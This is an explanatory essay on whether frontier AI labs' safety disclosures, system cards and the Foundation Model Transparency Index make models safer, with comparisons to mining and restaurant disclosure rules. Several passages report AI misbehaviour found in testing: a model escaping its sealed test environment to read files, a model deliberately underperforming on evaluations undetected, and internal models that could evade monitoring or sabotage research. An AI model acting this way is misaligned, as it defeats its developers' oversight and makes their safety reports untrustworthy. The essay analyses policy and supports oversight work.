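# Do frontier AI labs' public disclosures work? Evidence on transparency as a safety tool

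## How is publishing safety information supposed to make AI safer?

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the small number of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Their core products are foundation models, which are trained on very broad data and which other businesses build products on. Outsiders can use these models, but they mostly cannot see what dangers a company's staff found in testing, or how the company decided that a model was safe enough to release. Since 2023, several governments have tried to change this by getting the companies to publish more.

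### The documents

The oldest kind of disclosure is the model card. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018) as a short document to accompany a trained model, giving its intended uses and test results. Labs now often publish a much longer system card, which covers a model's abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. "Safety report" is the general term for both. A safety framework, by contrast, is a standing policy that sets out which dangers a developer tests for, what results it would consider too risky, and what it would then do.

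Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, runs to more than 200 pages and covers subjects from cyberattack skills to election integrity. The two names refer to the same model, with stricter and looser safeguards. Some of the findings are unflattering. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from the model's own misbehaviour from "very low" to "low". The card also reports that an outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sealed test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself.

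Those weapons judgements refer to thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework. Under OpenAI's similar policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cybersecurity if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working exploits for them without human help. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model had reached that level and was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

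The labs first promised such documents in voluntary pledges, with no legal penalty for breaking them. In 2023, leading companies pledged to the White House that they would report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to share more detail with trusted parties such as their home governments.

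### Five steps from a document to a safer model

Publishing safety information makes a model safer only if it changes what the company does. For that to happen, the company has to find something out about its model and publish it truthfully. Someone able to judge the material has to read it and be able to respond in a way the company would mind, such as buying elsewhere, suing, regulating, criticising or resigning. The company also has to anticipate that response and adjust.

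As an illustration, if each of the five steps held four times out of five, independently of the others, the whole chain would hold about one time in three (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real steps are not independent, because a company that expects no competent reader has less reason to write carefully or to run tests that might produce awkward results.

Disclosure can fail because developers haven't found the problems themselves. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) points out that disclosure can yield only what developers know, and that developers alone cannot fully understand a technology this new. Tests can also miss problems. When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected. A duty to publish bad results also gives a company some reason not to look for them.

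It is hard to ensure that labs publish truthfully, because a report can mislead by omission without containing a false sentence. Outside evaluators partly help. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, contributed a summary to the system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. METR (2026) explained that its staff wrote the first draft, that Anthropic could then review and edit it, and that METR approved the final text. METR was open about this arrangement, but readers of the card still cannot tell what changed between drafts.

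Disclosure also depends on readers, but few people can assess a 200-page technical document and fewer will. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz does, and he posted a section-by-section critique of the 5.2 card on 11 November, two days after METR posted its summary. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he has done so many of these that he now concentrates on what is new. The labs also recruit from the same small pool of people. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), discussed below, discloses that its co-author Kevin Klyman began a role at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled that year's scores. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, now works at Anthropic. Nothing suggests impropriety in either case, but moves like these further reduce the already small number of qualified outsiders.

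Even a reader who understands a disclosure may be unable to act on it. Someone who distrusts a restaurant can eat somewhere else, but someone who fears that a model will help a stranger build a weapon gains nothing by cancelling a subscription. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues make a similar point, noting that drivers protect themselves by wearing seat belts, but individuals cannot opt out of AI's effects on society. For the gravest risks, then, the readers who matter are mostly regulators, courts, big customers and employees, and each of them needs a way to act, such as a statute, a contract or protection against dismissal.

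Finally, a company that expects consequences from a disclosure may find it easier to change the document than its conduct, for example by writing more vaguely next time or publishing later.

### Bommasani's case for disclosure

In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2023) introduced a scorecard, the FMTI, that rates developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. They argue that social media companies grew while hiding how they moderated content and shared user data, and that this secrecy contributed to serious harm before outsiders understood what was going on. They saw foundation models heading the same way.

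The first premise is that the public cannot hold labs accountable for malpractice it cannot see. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Bommasani says that without transparency, regulators "can't even pose the right questions". The California report argues for publishing to everyone, not only officials, because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to spot technological harms. This premise is strong, but it establishes only that information is necessary for accountability, not that information produces it.

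The second argument for disclosure is that it helps research. Academics who study commercial models need to know what went into a model to interpret its outputs. This argument depends on fewer steps than the others because the benefit arrives almost as soon as a competent reader has the information.

Competition can discourage disclosure or encourage it. A developer that publishes its model's risks while its rivals stay silent may invite scrutiny from investors and regulators that the rivals escape, so nobody wants to go first. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues conclude that a rule binding everyone removes this disadvantage. The California report goes further and predicts a "race to the top", because once safety practices are public and verified, companies with weak ones stand out. Both arguments favour mandatory disclosure. If disclosure is voluntary, the same reasoning implies that companies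 will hold back, and Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve transparency on several of the most opaque topics.

The last premise is that disclosure gives legislators evidence for writing better laws later. If they know what companies already do, they can see what a mandate would change and where something stronger than transparency is needed. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma behind this premise: AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, while late ones may leave people unprotected. On this view, a disclosure law can be worth having even if it changes no company's behaviour, provided that legislators later use what they learn.

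Requests for disclosure may also prompt change from inside companies. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues suspected that some firms were silent on certain topics because nobody there had considered the question, and they hoped that staff working on responsible AI would use the Foundation Model Transparency Index to argue for openness. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the second edition, found higher scores and suggested that the index, together with other interventions, drives improvements in transparency. This is evidence that asking companies to publish can get them to publish, but it doesn't show whether they then run their models more safely.

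### "Trust but verify"

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked three scholars, Jennifer Tour Chayes, Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, for advice on governing generative AI. They led the resulting report, and Bommasani was one of its two lead writers, alongside Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. Bommasani's influence is clear from a sentence about how the effects of transparency are diffuse and hard to measure, which appears almost word for word in both the 2023 index paper and the 2025 report. The repetition suggests that the evidence had changed little in between. The report took no position on any particular bill, and Bommasani is not among the listed writers of Carnegie's 2026 guide to putting the report's ideas into practice.

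In the slogan, "trust" means letting developers, who know the technology best, design and publish their own safety practices, and "verify" means giving other people the means to check. The report proposes independent evaluation, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harmful incidents after release. These proposals match weak points in the chain fairly closely. Independent testers can find what a company missed or left out, and an employee with legal protection can contradict a misleading report. But testers need permission, and companies' terms of service often prohibited safety research. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a legal safe harbour. California's disclosure law, SB 53, has since adopted the report's general approach.

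### The objections in principle

The advocates raise most of the objections themselves. One is that a developer can be transparent without being responsible. Under the FMTI's 2023 rules, a developer that disclosed paying its data workers one cent an hour would earn the point for wages, while one that paid $20 but didn't disclose it would earn nothing. Bommasani replies that the index is meant to give facts to people who can act on them, not to rate conduct, and he described researchers as enabling "other actors with greater teeth". That is a fair answer as long as such actors exist.

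Companies can also game a measure. A developer could earn easy points by making trivial disclosures or by explaining why it will not disclose, since the 2023 index rewarded some explained refusals. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues reply that people should read the scores alongside other measures of business practice. This is the weakest of the replies, because it seems unlikely to do much to deter firms that merely copy others.

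Transparency-washing is the more serious worry. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute has argued that technology companies use talk of transparency to draw attention away from their power and their actual policies. A legislature might likewise pass a disclosure rule because it is easy, and then consider the matter settled. The California report argues that public disclosure, clear standards and a concrete plan for using the information make real accountability much more likely. The 2023 index paper accepts that transparency is no viable alternative to substantive change. So the two sides agree on the principle and differ only in predicting whether disclosure laws will lead to stronger laws or take their place.

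One security concern is that a safety report could help attackers. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues propose publishing general descriptions of risks, especially those already demonstrated in other models, and sending details of specific vulnerabilities first to those who can fix them. They borrow this approach from computer security, where secrecy has a poor record as a defence. The analogy works well for flaws that somebody can patch, but less well for knowledge about making a pathogen, because nobody can undo its release.

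To protect trade secrets, proponents of transparency suggest that companies publish what competitors already know and give the sensitive remainder to government in confidence. This protects the company, but it also means that only officials can review the most sensitive material. Both replies rest on the broader claim that the industry is far from the point where more transparency must reduce its security or profit. That claim is plausible for many basic facts, but it becomes harder to defend for information closer to a model's most dangerous abilities.

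### Evidence from mines and restaurants

Other industries have tried disclosure for longer, and economists have measured some of the results. One encouraging case is American mining. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required mine owners to include their safety records in any reports they file with the US securities regulator. The records were already public on a government website, so the law changed only where the information appeared.

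*The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared mines whose owners were subject to the rule with mines whose owners were not, before and after it took effect. Safety citations fell by 11 per cent and injuries by 13 per cent at the affected mines, relative to the others. Labour productivity also fell by about 0.9 per cent, as one would expect if the mines were really spending time on safety. The comparison controls for anything that affected all mines equally, but not for a shock that affected listed companies more. The researchers suggested stock-market pressure as a likely mechanism.

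Restaurant hygiene grades were for years the textbook example of successful disclosure. From 1998, Los Angeles County had restaurants display the letter grade from their latest inspection in the window. The design was hard to improve on, since diners saw a single letter at the door as they decided where to eat. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by 20 per cent.

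The health result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined it with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck Southern California shortly before grading began, so illness was going to fall anyway. When they ran the same test on other Southern California counties, which had not changed their grading, they found the same apparent effect. (Daniel Ho later served as a senior adviser on the California report.) Inspection scores did rise, but inspectors award those scores, and Ho had earlier found, in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), that nearly every restaurant in San Diego received an A. Grading may still have made some kitchens cleaner, but these findings remove the best evidence that it made diners safer.

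Two cases cannot establish much, but simplicity does not explain why one disclosure seems to have worked better than the other. Restaurant letter grades are simple and have no demonstrated effect on illness, while the safety table in mining companies' financial filings seems to have reduced injuries. The mining rule put an existing safety record, much of it compiled by federal inspectors, in front of investors who could sell their shares. The same inspectors could still fine a mine or shut part of it down. Restaurant grades reached far more people, but diners learn very little from them because almost every restaurant gets the same grade.

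System cards lack some features of the mining rule. The developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results, and investors and regulators have no common record for comparing companies' figures. Outside testing and legal powers could fill part of this gap, but only if the companies disclose enough for anyone to check.

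## How much do the labs disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure what AI companies publish, and has appeared three times since October 2023. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 to 58, then fell to 41. Most of that fall came from a change in which companies the index covered, but a few large developers also started publishing less.

### How the index works

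Each edition scores a company on its flagship model. Of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition, 34 are "upstream" and concern what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, abilities, risks and safeguards. The last 36 are "downstream" and cover who uses the model, what the company forbids, and how it monitors for problems after release.

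Companies can submit a report answering all 100 questions. For those that decline, the index team searches public documents. Two team members score every answer independently. In 2025 they agreed 89.4 per cent of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then see their draft scores and can dispute them, correct mistakes or publish more. Wan and colleagues report that this step raised scores by 9.7 points on average, so a gap of a few points between two companies may reflect little more than how much effort each put into its replies.

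The "basic model properties" indicator shows how strict the scoring can be. To earn the point, a company must disclose the kinds of input the model accepts, what it produces, its size, its components and its architecture. According to the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the centre that runs the index, Google disclosed the inputs, outputs and general type of architecture for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but not the size or components, and scored zero. Anthropic lost the same point. It objected, according to CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, that the indicator should be split up so that it got credit for what it did share. The objection has some merit, since a company that discloses three of the five items gets the same score as one that discloses none.

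The scorers also largely take companies at their word. For example, Anthropic earned a point for disclosing which other models Claude derives from by stating that it develops Claude independently, though the entry lists no supporting document. The index therefore measures whether a company has published an answer, not whether it is true.

### Three editions

The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index used public sources to score 10 companies on 100 questions. Meta scored highest, with 54 out of 100, and Amazon lowest, with 12. The 2024 edition kept the same questions but drew on reports requested from companies, 14 of which submitted one. The top score rose to 85.

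Much of that improvement came from asking companies for information. They disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and these disclosures accounted for about half of the points earned by each of three smaller developers, AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Several companies revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used for training. Others merely clarified that they did not use human labour to create training data, or explained how they enforced their usage rules.

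The 2025 edition covered 13 companies, with an average of 40.69. The table gives their scores, along with the points they earned on two groups of five questions about risks and about safeguards built into the model. (Wan and colleagues print lower totals for Anthropic and Meta in one passage, but only the figures below fit their average.)

| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) |
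|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | 5 | 4 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | 3 | 4 |
| Google | 41 | −6 | 1 | 2 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | 2 | 3 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | 0 | 1 |
| Midjourney | 14 | new | 0 | 0 |
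| xAI | 14 | new | 0 | 0 |

### How much of the 2025 fall is real?

The headline fall of 17 points compares the average scores of two different groups of companies. The four companies added in 2025 averaged about 22, while the published averages imply that the five that left after 2024 had averaged in the low to mid 60s. The nine companies scored in both years fell by only five or six points on average, so roughly two-thirds of the headline fall comes from the change in which companies were scored.

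The questions changed too. The team kept only 9 indicators the same, adapted 36 from old ones and added 55 new ones. It relaxed some requirements, so companies now have to name only their five largest data sources rather than all of them, but it tightened others. A company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as vaguely as "text generation". Now it has to list the abilities it trained for in the later stages of development. A company that published exactly the same information in both years could therefore lose points, though IBM and Writer improved their scores despite the harder test.

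Participation also fell. In 2024, 14 of the 19 companies contacted submitted reports, or 74 per cent. In 2025 only 7 of 23 did, or 30 per cent, as Bommasani and colleagues note on the index's results page. The companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, while the six whose reports the index team wrote averaged 25. The gap exists partly because companies can reveal things that no outsider could have found, and partly because secretive companies don't submit reports. Wan and colleagues tried to separate the two causes by looking at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as released code or a model change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of those six points and the others 3.5, a much narrower gap.

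Meta submitted its own report in both years, so a missing submission cannot explain its 29-point fall. Its score fell in all three domains, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that the company published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Mistral's 37-point fall is harder to interpret. The company submitted a report in 2024 but not in 2025, and its flagship changed from a model that anyone could download to one that Mistral does not offer for download. That change is a real loss of openness, but the missing submission probably makes the loss look larger. The falls at Amazon (2 points), Anthropic (5) and Google (6) are too small to mean much after such a large change in the questions.

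The clearest evidence of decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had once made public. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, the computing power it used and the resulting energy use and carbon emissions. In 2025 it disclosed none of these. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta listed the categories of harmful behaviour it considered when building Llama 2, but published no such list for Llama 4.

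These examples are not a full count, and they vary in importance. OpenAI no longer names its cloud provider, which has little effect on safety. Its reduced disclosure about how it catches misuse matters more. The GPT-4 system card described automated detection, human reviewers, and penalties ranging from warnings to bans. For o3, the model scored in 2025, the nearest equivalent was a line about refusing to generate certain images.

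The withdrawals also show that the gains of 2024 could be reversed. Companies had published more when asked, but nothing obliged them to publish the same facts about their next model.

### What the companies publish about safety

Twelve of the 13 companies published test results showing what their models could do. Only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish less about risks because the information may help someone sue them, whereas good capability results help sell a model.

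Companies also disclosed few details about their safeguards. Eight listed the safeguards they had trained into their models, and five of them explained which safeguard addressed which risk. Only three, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, reported how well any of their safeguards worked. Without that information, readers can't tell whether a company's safeguards succeeded.

Seven companies published their thresholds for unacceptable risk. Five, not including Google or Meta, named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks.

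No company disclosed train-test overlap, which is the share of a test's questions that also appear in the model's training data. To earn this point, a company has to report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes and explain how it measured the overlap. A model trained on a test's questions may score well from memory, so without these figures outsiders cannot tell how much of a score reflects real ability. The indicator covers only capability tests, but a model trained on the prompts that safety testers later use could also appear safer than it is.

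Disclosure did improve on one safety topic, how companies protect their models from theft, and the index seems to be part of the reason. An earlier study of companies' White House commitments found that 11 of 16 signatories had published nothing about these protections. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies disclosed theirs. The two groups of companies differ, so the comparison is imperfect, but Wan and colleagues say the index led some companies to make new disclosures.

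### Why the big labs cluster in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Their scores range from 31 to 46. xAI, which also builds frontier models, is at the bottom of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that the five companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but gain little from a high one, though they know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures.

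The scores by domain suggest that this explanation, though plausible, is incomplete. Anthropic and OpenAI each earned at most 3 of the 34 upstream points. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and companies regard their use of computing power as a competitive secret. Anthropic earned at least 43 of the 66 points outside that domain, or about two-thirds. The big labs also have the staff to write detailed usage policies, which earn points downstream.

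IBM and Writer face different pressures because they sell mainly to businesses. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it has more reason than an ordinary user to ask what is in it. IBM and Writer may also have less to protect. IBM said its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million to build, and Writer said its own cost $7–8 million. No other company disclosed a figure. In general, the developers thought to use the most computing power disclosed the least about it.

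The index's scores on risks and safeguards are a better guide to safety reporting than its totals. OpenAI finished only four points ahead of Meta overall, but it earned seven of the ten points on risks and safeguards, while Meta earned one. Writer's total was more than twice OpenAI's, but it earned only four of those ten points.

Even these points are a poor guide to how thorough a company's testing was. IBM and Anthropic each earned one point on risk evaluation. IBM's answer consisted of scores for seven kinds of harm, such as violence and leaking personal information. Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 covered weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, autonomous behaviour and attempts by the model to hide its abilities.

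The transparency index rates disclosure rather than conduct, so a high score is also no evidence that a company is safe. The *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades both. It put Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the top, whereas OpenAI came only seventh in the transparency index. The two rankings are more similar at the bottom, where the safety index placed xAI seventh and Mistral last. But the institute's grades partly reward transparency, so they aren't an independent check on whether more open companies are safer.

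### EleutherAI's critique

Soon after the first edition appeared, Nathan Lambert and three co-authors published a sharp critique through EleutherAI, a research group that builds and releases open models. They argued that the index measured how well a company documents a commercial product, rather than how transparent its model is. They or their institutions had been involved in BLOOM-Z, an open research model that the index had scored, so they had a stake in the result. By their count, BLOOM-Z deserved 85 points, when the top score that year was 54.

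Some of their complaints are about plain errors. The index said BLOOM-Z's makers had not disclosed who owned the computers that trained it, although the paper linked from the model's documentation named the owner. Other complaints are about questions that made no sense for a free research release. People can download BLOOM-Z and run it on their own machines, so its makers have no way to know how many people it affects or which industries use it.

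EleutherAI's deeper objection is that a company can game the scoring by hiring people to produce paperwork that reveals nothing useful. In 2023, OpenAI earned half the points for methods and basic facts about GPT-4, though in EleutherAI's view it disclosed nothing of substance on either. Releasing a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its training data would let outsiders check a developer's claims, but doing so was worth only 3 points out of 100.

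The 2025 redesign addresses part of this, and Lambert was one of three people thanked for reviewing the new indicators. Vague descriptions earn fewer points. OpenAI, for example, received none for basic information about o3. A company that claims outsiders can reproduce its tests now has to release the code and prompts. Developers that rent their computers can earn the energy-use point by explaining which figures their supplier holds. Wan and colleagues also report how much scores changed while companies were responding, which EleutherAI had asked to see.

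Researchers can still miss public information. In 2025 the team tried using an AI agent alongside its own researchers to search for information on the six companies that had not submitted reports. For an average company, the agent found relevant material that the researchers had overlooked on 13 of the 100 indicators, while the researchers found more than the agent on 8. Adding the agent made the 2025 scores more reliable, but the researchers' omissions also suggest that the companies' disclosures are scattered and that an ordinary reader has little chance of finding what specialists with a checklist missed.

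The index's treatment of open release has changed only a little. Releasing weights still earns one point, and a handful of other indicators reward sharing code, data or enough detail to reproduce results. The team accepts that the index measures companies rather than models. It now says it wants to assess companies as organisations, and has added questions about their internal structure and oversight. That is a reasonable aim, but it makes the index unsuitable as a measure of scientific openness.

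The complaint about paperwork has become stronger, because companies score much better when they write their own reports. Anthropic made a related point when asked how many outsiders had early access to Claude 4. It replied that it was "not clear" how the number of such customers reflected its responsibility. The index was never meant to rate responsibility, but it is fair to ask who would use that number.

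### Since December 2025

The 2025 edition is still the latest, and it scored models that the leading labs have since replaced. It also came too early to capture the effect of new laws. The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, with penalties due to start in August 2026. Wan and colleagues expected this to raise scores in the next edition.

There is little sign so far that developers of open models have become more forthcoming about data. An August 2026 analysis in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI calls for. Such disclosure is possible, since the same report describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, training data and code.

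## Can outsiders learn what they need from the labs' safety reports?

The transparency index mostly measures whether a company has published something. To judge whether a new model is safe, outsiders also need the report to arrive in time and to contain enough evidence to test the company's conclusion. In 2025 several big labs published their reports late or not at all.

### Late reports in 2025

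Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without publishing any results from its safety tests. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The next day Tulsee Doshi, who led product for Gemini, said this was because the release was "experimental", and that Google would publish a model card when it launched the finished version. But by then, as TIME later pointed out, Google had already rolled the model out to all of its hundreds of millions of free users.

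The model card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release, and ran to six pages. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reported his view that Google had either released the model before it finished testing, or had finished and was holding back the results until a fuller launch. The first would be a safety failure and the second only a publishing policy, but outsiders could not tell which was true.

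On 28 April Google added a 17-page document detailing specific tests. It concluded that the model showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, and mentioned outside testers without naming them. A longer technical report followed in late June, according to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*.

On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI published a letter in which 60 UK lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments it made in Seoul. They asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers. Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments and that testers including the UK's AI Security Institute had checked Gemini 2.5. But it told TIME that the institute had received the model only after its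 release.

Whether Google broke its promises depends on which promise is at issue. The companies pledged to report publicly on their models but set no deadline, so a late model card arguably complies. Even PauseAI's *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* says only that the delay violated the "spirit" of the promise to assess risks before deployment. PauseAI's stronger charge, which is hard to rebut, is that Google broke a different promise, to explain how governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google did not answer Fortune's direct questions about this in April and did not name its testers until August.

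OpenAI also published a safety report late that year. It launched Deep Research, a tool that browses the web and writes up what it finds, in February 2025 and released the report 22 days later, although it said it had already tested the tool rigorously. In April it released GPT-4.1 with no safety report at all. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because its reasoning models, such as o3, did better on many benchmarks. Yet it also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found some risks below the company's danger thresholds. Kahn and Nolan noted that outsiders could not know whether the newer model had crossed those thresholds. In late August, TIME reported that xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4, which had come out in July, and gave no explanation from the company.

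OpenAI has reported on its leading 2026 models in more depth. According to its *Scheming research* page, the evaluator Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception and sabotage for the model's July system card, and compared the model with pre-release versions. Like OpenAI and Anthropic, Google now routinely releases models with results from tests of how well they can do software engineering and AI research.

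### What a safety claim needs

Suppose a developer reports that its model answered 60 per cent of a set of virology questions correctly, and concludes that the model could not help anyone make a biological weapon. A reader can't judge that claim without five pieces of information:

- **Method:** what the testers asked, and how hard they tried to bring out the model's full ability. A model that refuses to answer may still know the answer.
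- **Baseline:** how well experts do on the same questions, or beginners with a search engine.
- **Threshold:** what score the developer would have considered too dangerous, ideally fixed before the test.
- **Result:** the score itself, and how uncertain it is.
- **Reasoning:** why a score on written questions should predict what someone could do in a laboratory.

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report is an example of a published case that falls short on these points. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed that argument with access to some unpublished material.

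Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how its staff used the model. METR objected to the method because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. The survey also needed a baseline for how far to trust the answers, since METR's earlier research had shown that respondents to such surveys are often badly calibrated. In reporting the result, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The threshold was also questionable, because Anthropic's argument concerned full automation, and AI could contribute to the same danger by greatly speeding up research well before that point.

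METR concluded that Anthropic's reasoning did not hold up, and that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report's evidence alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because better evidence had become available since the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reader who had only the report therefore had no good reason to believe its conclusion, even though it was probably right.

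The quality of these documents varies even within one company. In March, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's report on whether the same model might sabotage its developer's work and found the evidence generally clear. Anthropic invited both reviews, so we can't judge from them how good the evidence is at labs that don't invite outside review.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a wider but shallower survey. It covers the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models anyone can download) on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. All but two had a model card, and 75 per cent had fields about safety. Many of those fields held only a general warning, for example that the model "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe any tests or the conditions under which the model fails. Such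 a warning supplies none of the five items above. Most of these cards are very unlike a frontier lab's system card, so the finding doesn't transfer directly.

Even a careful, honest report can be wrong if the company is mistaken about its own systems. In May 2025 Anthropic began deploying models with filters meant to block help with biological weapons. In its next Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, it disclosed that until April 2026 those filters had not been running on some of its traffic. The Next Web reported the scale in its headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A security blogger noted in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had missed the gap for eleven months. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the error, but during those months even an expert outsider could not have found it by reading the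 company's descriptions of its safeguards.

### What release-time reports miss

A system card describes a model at the time of its release. Labs also use models internally, often to build the next ones. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, April 2026) proposes what companies should publish about internal use. It focuses on models that do "privileged" work inside a lab, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models or maintaining the company's infrastructure. If such a model had hidden goals, or if an attacker had tampered with it, it could skew safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt the data that trains its successor.

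A company could add a section on internal use to each system card, but Charnock and colleagues point out that this would miss any internal use unrelated to the model being released. A model that is never released may not get a card. Anthropic's August Risk Report, which covers a period of time rather than a single product, disclosed an internal system called Model 2 that the company has no plans to release. Without a periodic report, outsiders might never have learned about it.

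The proposal covers four subjects: what internal models can do, what the company uses them for, what safeguards apply and who oversees them. Charnock and colleagues single out four disclosures as the most useful for the least trouble:

- which worrying behaviours the company watches for, and how it plans to respond;
- how the abilities of internal models differ from those of public ones;
- which safeguards apply to internal models;
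- what share of the changes to its training process a human expert reviews, and how.

The last would be especially informative because it would show how much people still check the work that shapes future models. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. They would publish a summary and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. California's SB 53 already requires quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments, but the summaries go to the state, and the law doesn't specify these details.

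Companies have some reason to resist disclosure. Revealing a sudden shift of computing power towards internal research could alarm competitors and lead them to speed up. A detailed account of how a lab monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. Confidential reporting partly addresses both concerns. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge that a company may look less closely at its own practices if it has to disclose whatever it finds, and confidential reporting does less to solve that problem.

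They also accept that outsiders would struggle to verify the reports, but they think companies would have little incentive to mislead because regulators could later use the written record against them. This seems optimistic, because a written record deters lying only if someone can eventually discover the lie, and internal deployment is where outsiders see least.

Outsiders learn more when labs give them direct access. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks from AI agents used inside the companies, and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to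 its conclusions.

### Who uses the reports?

In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face. They also wrote detailed cards for 42 popular open models that had little or no documentation, and found a moderate association with higher weekly downloads. But Chae and colleagues found essentially no relationship between a model's downloads and how much safety and governance information its card contained.

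These results are compatible. Adding a card to a model may attract some users, even though differences in quality and reputation matter far more across hundreds of models. But downloads are a poor measure of whether disclosure works as a safety tool. A fuller card may attract people because it explains how to run the model, and neither study shows that anyone read the part about risks or chose a safer model as a result.

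The evidence also leaves out the people disclosure is often supposed to serve. Ordinary chatbot users don't download models, so neither study covers them. A business choosing between Claude and GPT may well read a system card, but neither study shows a business rejecting a model because of one.

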